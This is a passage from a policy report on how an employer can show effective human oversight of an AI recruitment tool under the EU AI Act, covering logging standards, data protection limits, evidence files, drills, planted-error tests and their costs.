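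A hash chain proves that log entries are unchanged, but not that they were true or complete when they were written. In the Tuesday drill, the screen showed "paused" while the mailing module sent three more emails. If a log entry had contained the same mistake, a hash chain would have preserved it. Janssen adds that a bare log, even with perfect integrity, contains no information about who could have intervened.

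AESIA's separate guide to records (2025) treats integrity more broadly, so logs should be accurate and complete as well as free from unauthorised changes. The employer can check accuracy by comparing a sample of entries with the emails that applicants received. It can check completeness by making ten overrides on a test copy of the system and counting how many appear in the log.

### Two logging standards, neither final by June 2026

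ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard in preparation on AI system logging. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and covers logging under the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundations and the European one links them to the Act so that conformity can create a legal presumption.

In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that neither it nor prEN 18229-1 was finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for comment and voting on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That misses the end-of-2026 target in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*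 (2025), but is six months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. The first AI Act standard to appear, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers providers' quality management.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page, gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry can record. Under the draft, the provider's technical documentation should also specify any interaction with human controllers and justify the accuracy of timestamps. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, states that interventions by users or operators trigger logging.

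The required information listed in VDE's summary is mainly about errors and how the system handled them. The list includes user IDs "where privacy permits", but not who had the authority to intervene or how long they had to do so. A vendor might therefore conform to the standard and still supply logs that fail Janssen's test.

Like the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1 is mainly for providers. The contents list in iTeh Standards's preview includes a clause on events that help deployers monitor the system and another on the instructions for use. Until the standards are final, an employer can ask its vendor whether the tool logs overrides and permission changes, and include logging of both in the contract.

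### Limits on recording staff

A log that records who could have stopped a rejection also records when a recruiter worked and how quickly she handled each case. Like her test results, this is personal data, so the employer needs a lawful basis for collecting it. The employer must also collect only what its stated purpose requires and delete it when that purpose no longer applies.

To show that someone could intervene, the employer needs to know who was on duty, what their account allowed them to do, when the alert reached them and what they did. It does not need keystrokes, screen recordings or webcam footage. Using these to prove that the recruiter was paying attention would be far more intrusive and would still not show what she noticed, which a planted-error test measures directly.

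The employer can identify the reviewer in the log by a code, such as R-07, and keep the list of names in a separate file that few people can open. An inspector who needs her name can ask for it. The code is still personal data because the employer can link it to her, but it makes casual misuse harder. Similarly, the employer can log an applicant's application number instead of a copy of the CV.

The employer should also restrict how managers use the log. If managers rank recruiters by their logged speed, the employer is using the data for a purpose it may never have announced.

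If logging is likely to create a high risk for staff or applicants, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before the logging starts. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the information in the provider's instructions for that assessment.

### What to put in the evidence file

The table below lists each item with the claim it supports. "Required" means the document or record is mandatory under EU law. "Recommended" means AESIA recommends the item, or the activity it documents, in its non-binding guidance. The optional items come from this report's own analysis.

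| Item | Claim it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions for use | The employer knows which oversight measures to carry out | Required from the provider (Article 13) |
| Automatic logs | The system and its controls behaved as described between drills | Required if under the deployer's control (Article 26(6)) |
| Reports of risks and serious incidents | The employer acted when it found a problem | Required when one occurs (Article 26(5)) |
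| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The employer planned its oversight before use | Required for public bodies and certain others (Article 27) |
| Data protection impact assessment | The employer considered the effects on staff and applicants | Required if the risk is high (GDPR, Article 35) |
| Governance model and level of autonomy | Each person has a defined role | Recommended |
| Acceptance test results | The controls worked before launch | Recommended |
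| Training records with evaluations | The overseers understand the tool | Recommended |
| Record of the system's and the person's actions | Overrides changed real decisions | Recommended |
| Results of planted-error tests | The overseers notice wrong outputs | Recommended |
| Business continuity plan | The employer can cope while the tool is stopped | Recommended |
| Appointment letters | The overseers may act without asking | Optional |
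| Permission history and rota | Someone could intervene at a given time | Optional |
| Drill records, including failures and reruns | People can stop the tool within the intervention window | Optional |

The authority originally asked whether a person could have stopped the rejections, and the items that best show this are all optional. An employer that kept only the required documents might be able to reconstruct every rejection but not show that anyone had the power to prevent it.

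The file is easier to use if it opens with the claims instead of a list of documents. One claim might be that any recruiter on duty can halt the tool within 60 minutes of an alert. Below it, the employer would list the drills that support the claim, the Saturday failure and its correction, and the two Sundays without cover. Those Sundays are consistent with the claim but show that it doesn't cover every hour the tool runs.

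Every item needs a date and a software version. The employer should keep superseded items for as long as someone could challenge the decisions made at the time. If an applicant complains in September about a rejection in March, the authority will want to know who could have stopped it in March.

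## What a passed demonstration proves

Suppose the employer corrects every fault its drill exposed, runs the scenarios again and passes. On 14 March, a recruiter halts version 4.3 of the recruitment tool 24 minutes after an alert, and no rejections go out afterwards. She catches 33 of 40 planted errors, just above the pass mark of 80%. Researchers disagree about how much an inspector should conclude from such a result. Some doubt that most deployers can afford the tests. One argues that a regulator cannot verify an overseer's skill, and others fear that human oversight lends credibility to systems nobody should use.

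### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum place compliance tests on a range from checklists to experiments.

A checklist takes little effort and can be useful. Punzi and colleagues have written one for AI recruitment that asks who is responsible for oversight, how much AI literacy overseers need and whether the design includes mandatory human steps. An employer that can't name a responsible person has quickly found a serious gap. Checklists also improve as people run tests. After the Saturday drill, any employer can ask whether the weekend deputy's own account can pause the tool, and can find out with little effort.

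But somebody has to think of the question first, and Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that the possible items are endless, from an overseer's skills to the longest time she should spend on the task.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors the overseers catch and whether their overrides are correct. This gives direct evidence, but running the experiment takes people trained in psychology or a related field, and one study is often not enough. A bank can't assume that a result from radiologists holds for its loan officers. Some requirements have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so the employer has to choose one before it can test whether a recruiter's overrides are fair.

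Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This saves money, but a checklist can also be clear but misleading, as this employer's would have been before its first drill. A safer rule is to test whatever the overseer must do to prevent serious harm, even if the checklist shows no problem, and to rely on documents for the rest. The employer would then drill stopping the system and plant errors about foreign certificates, but only check that the manual is up to date.

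### Bauer's case for liability

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer raises the more basic objection that Article 14 requires a capability that a regulator can verify no better than a client can. An inspector can see that an employer trained a recruiter and assigned her to oversee an AI tool, but not whether she would catch the tool's mistakes. The finished work doesn't show this either, because a good tool makes nearly all of it look competent. Her skill also fades when the tool works well, because she seldom needs to use that skill.

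Bauer concludes that a firm can certify the skill only by promising to pay when an error gets through. He calls such a firm a "provider", meaning a seller of expert services such as a radiology practice, but under the AI Act it would usually be the deployer.

He discloses that he founded and manages Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a compliance advisory firm, and that he wrote and published a book for practitioners based on this work. Such a firm could gain business if companies stopped trusting ordinary compliance records. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

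Suppose two agencies screen applicants for client companies with the same AI tool, which makes five serious errors in every 100 jobs. One agency is practised at catching them and catches four of the five, while the other is unpractised and catches one. Both consider charging clients an extra €200 per job and promising to pay them €10,000 for each error that gets through.

| Per 100 jobs | Practised agency | Unpractised agency |
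|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 1 | 4 |
| Extra fees | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Payments to clients | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| Result | €10,000 gain | €20,000 loss |

Only the practised agency can afford the promise, so a client can infer skill from it.

This depends on clients being able to prove the errors. If they can prove only half, the promised sum must be twice their loss to compensate them fully on average, and some courts refuse to enforce sums out of proportion to the interest they protect. Bauer knows of no court that has decided whether keeping human skill behind AI work is an interest that justifies a larger sum. He accepts that a ruling against it would falsify his model of the law in that country. The promise is also worth only what the firm can pay, and some general liability policies have excluded generative AI since January 2026. The proposed AI Liability Directive was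 meant to ease problems of evidence, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

The promise of compensation fits the recruitment case badly. An employer that screens its own applicants has no client, and a rejected nurse has no contract to claim under. She probably doesn't know that the tool misread her diploma. Compensation also comes after the harm, whereas Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks.

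The word "only" is also too strong. A companion paper, *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), considers an insurer that audits a firm's training logs, staffing rosters and drills for handling exceptions, and so sees the firm's practice far more directly than a client does. If the audit is precise enough and its results reach clients, the promise becomes redundant. A market surveillance authority can ask for much the same records. It may also have a better reason to look at them, because an insurer acting alone in Bauer's model never pays for an audit. Where insurers charge a whole profession one rate, an audit would show that the competent firms deserve a lower premium.

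Drills and planted errors provide better evidence than records, because they let the employer observe a skill that can't be seen in finished work. Bauer's point about fading skill is harder to answer, since a test in March doesn't show what she can do in November.

### How long a result holds

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. Before they worked with AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using AI for some colonoscopies, they found adenomas in 22.4% of those they did without it. The study was observational, other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, and the paper carries a correction.

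Bauer also calculates the smallest share of cases that people must work through, instead of merely approving, to keep their skill constant:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is how often the AI fails, *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* is how fast people learn. As the AI becomes more reliable, *π* falls and the required share rises. In his calibration, radiologists whose AI fails in 10% of cases must work through 92% of all cases, and software developers whose AI fails in 30% must work through 75%. These figures are illustrative and rest on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures.

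*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models learning slightly differently. People learn little from an AI that never fails, because they get no practice at catching errors, or from one that always fails, because it gives them little useful output to learn from. When people are fully engaged, the skill they gain is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), which is 0.09 at a failure rate of 10% and about 0.01 at 1%, so they learn about one ninth as much at the lower rate.

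Practice on planted errors can replace some of the missing failures, but overseers who only watch can still lose track of what the system is doing, as *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns. Having recruiters decide 5% of applications before they see the score would keep them involved in the work. At 400 applications a day, they would decide 20 this way, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each.

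Nobody can yet calculate how long the March result stays valid. Bauer acknowledges that no study gives a catch rate for a given amount of practice, and *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, the later version of Langer, Lazar and Baum's paper, leaves open when to retest. The employer can at least spread its test over the year, with ten planted errors among 250 cases each quarter. The four quarterly tests together take each recruiter 50 hours, the same as one annual test. Ten errors are too few to detect a small decline, but a fall from eight catches to three would be a clear warning.

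### Passing without being ready

A pass can mislead even on the day of the test, because an employer that stages its own drill will tend to choose a fault it has already thought of. Letting an outsider design one scenario a year would help, and would take perhaps two days of a consultant's time.

The employer should also look for failures in live use. Complaints are one source of evidence, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises against judging an objection process by the number of complaints alone, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. An employer that receives no complaints should check that applicants can find the form and that a different recruiter re-examines each case.

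Preparation can inflate the result. If recruiters take a refresher course on Monday and the test on Tuesday, their scores measure what they remember after one day. To avoid this, the employer can pick the test shift at random from the whole rota and record a failure if nobody is there. This causes some disruption, since the shift may be on the busiest morning of the month or on a Sunday, when the tester earns overtime.

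The test copy may also have come to differ from the live tool. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, lists what an organisation should be able to show about an override months later, including what the person saw, the confidence score, the model version and whether intervention was possible. After each release, the employer can record these items for one live decision and one test decision and compare them. That takes an hour or two, plus whatever the vendor charges for the copy. However much the employer spends, the test will still differ from live use because mistakes on the copy don't hurt a real applicant.

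Rewards can do more damage than any of these. If managers earn a bonus for a high pass rate, they will have recruiters practise on last year's cases, and the recruiters may learn to override every rejection that involves a foreign diploma. The pressure in daily work is often the opposite. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A recruiter could therefore check outputs carefully during the test but not during the rest of the year.

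The employer can use new cases each time, although this makes scores harder to compare between years. It can also combine numbers with a review of individual cases, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* advises. Having someone who didn't make the decisions read 20 of them a month, with the reasons, would take 60 hours a year at 15 minutes each.

### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

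Passing the demonstration, even honestly, does not show that anyone should be using the system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and let agencies blame the staff who operate them.

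Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thought the people who chose to buy and use it bore more of the responsibility.

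He adds that better oversight would not solve this. If overseers caught every wrong match, critics would find it harder to argue that the police shouldn't use facial recognition at all. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify it in writing, with experiments showing that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval. They would then keep monitoring how staff use it.

Green defines oversight as judging individual outputs, and his evidence mainly concerns people who do that, so his findings apply less to someone who watches the rejection rate and stops the tool. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy and data quality, and Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite them. A planted-error test before launch would supply some of the evidence Green wants. But his second criticism still applies, because the recruiter could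 pass every drill on a tool that should never have screened nurses. The employer needs to justify using the tool at all, by comparing it with other ways of handling applications.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports it. They consider the phrase probably humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on decisions.

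Their argument is about language and includes no measurements, but a deployer can meet their demand. An applicant learns very little from "A human reviews every rejection", whereas someone can check the claim that "In March, our recruiter caught 33 of 40 errors planted in a test of version 4.3". An employer that shortened this claim to "independently tested human oversight" would be humanwashing again.

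### The case for oversight duties

Gaube and colleagues defend oversight as one deliberate layer of a larger safety system. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so it can be worthwhile without being perfect. On the Saturday of the first drill, the deputy stopped the tool more than two hours late, after four wrong rejections had gone out. But another 24 were still on hold and would have gone out if nobody had stopped it.

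Their hiring example shows how several layers of oversight can work together. An AI system scores recorded interviews, and poor sound leads to bad transcripts and lower scores, especially for people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager checks the sound and transcript for each applicant, while a technician compares scores across groups. A compliance officer then assesses whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. Writing these roles down also exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other, which a drill with one recruiter would not have revealed.

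Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness. The employer's 24-minute stop is evidence of handover, meaning a person can take over when the system fails. The 33 catches are evidence of error detection. The employer has not tested the most demanding level, synergy, at which a person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Synergy may be hard to achieve. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, with losses in decision tasks. Such a team could still do better than people on their own, but to test this, the employer would have to give recruiters comparable cases without the tool. At five minutes each, 1,000 cases would take another 83 hours. Article 14 doesn't require synergy, but the comparison would help answer Green's question about whether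 to use the tool.

### What proof costs, and what a small deployer can do

For the employer with two recruiters and 220 working days a year, the basic programme might take this long:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Four drills, with three people for four hours each | 48 |
| Planted-error tests for two recruiters | 100 |
| Two experts agreeing the right answers for 40 cases | 20 |
| Monthly review of 20 real decisions | 60 |
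| Deciding 5% of applications before seeing the score | 367 |
| Total | 595 |

That is more than a third of a full-time job, and most of it is spent maintaining skills. Reading all 88,000 applications by hand would take about 7,300 hours, so the programme takes roughly 8% of that time. An employer that considers this too much is either saving very little with the tool or has not counted the time needed to oversee it.

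Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that small businesses without a compliance department may avoid AI because they can't tell what the law expects. For a firm with eight employees and 240 applications a year, a planted-error test for one person would take 50 hours, while reading every application takes 20. The firm can instead let the tool sort applications but have the owner read each one before she sees the tool's score, and send any rejection herself. She then needs perhaps an hour to check that the tool sends nothing on its own and that she and her deputy can switch it off.

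That option is reasonable because the firm has few applications and little automation. The firm's size alone would not justify it, because Article 26(2) also applies to small deployers. A two-doctor practice that uses AI to propose insulin doses could harm a patient as badly as a hospital could.

The practice could share the cost of preparing test cases with other practices, or ask the vendor for a ready-made set. But it could not rely on the vendor's results alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that people over-rely on AI partly because of motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. So the doctors would have to take the test themselves, in their own practice and with the time they normally have for a patient. If they can't spare the hours for that, they should keep working out the doses without the system.
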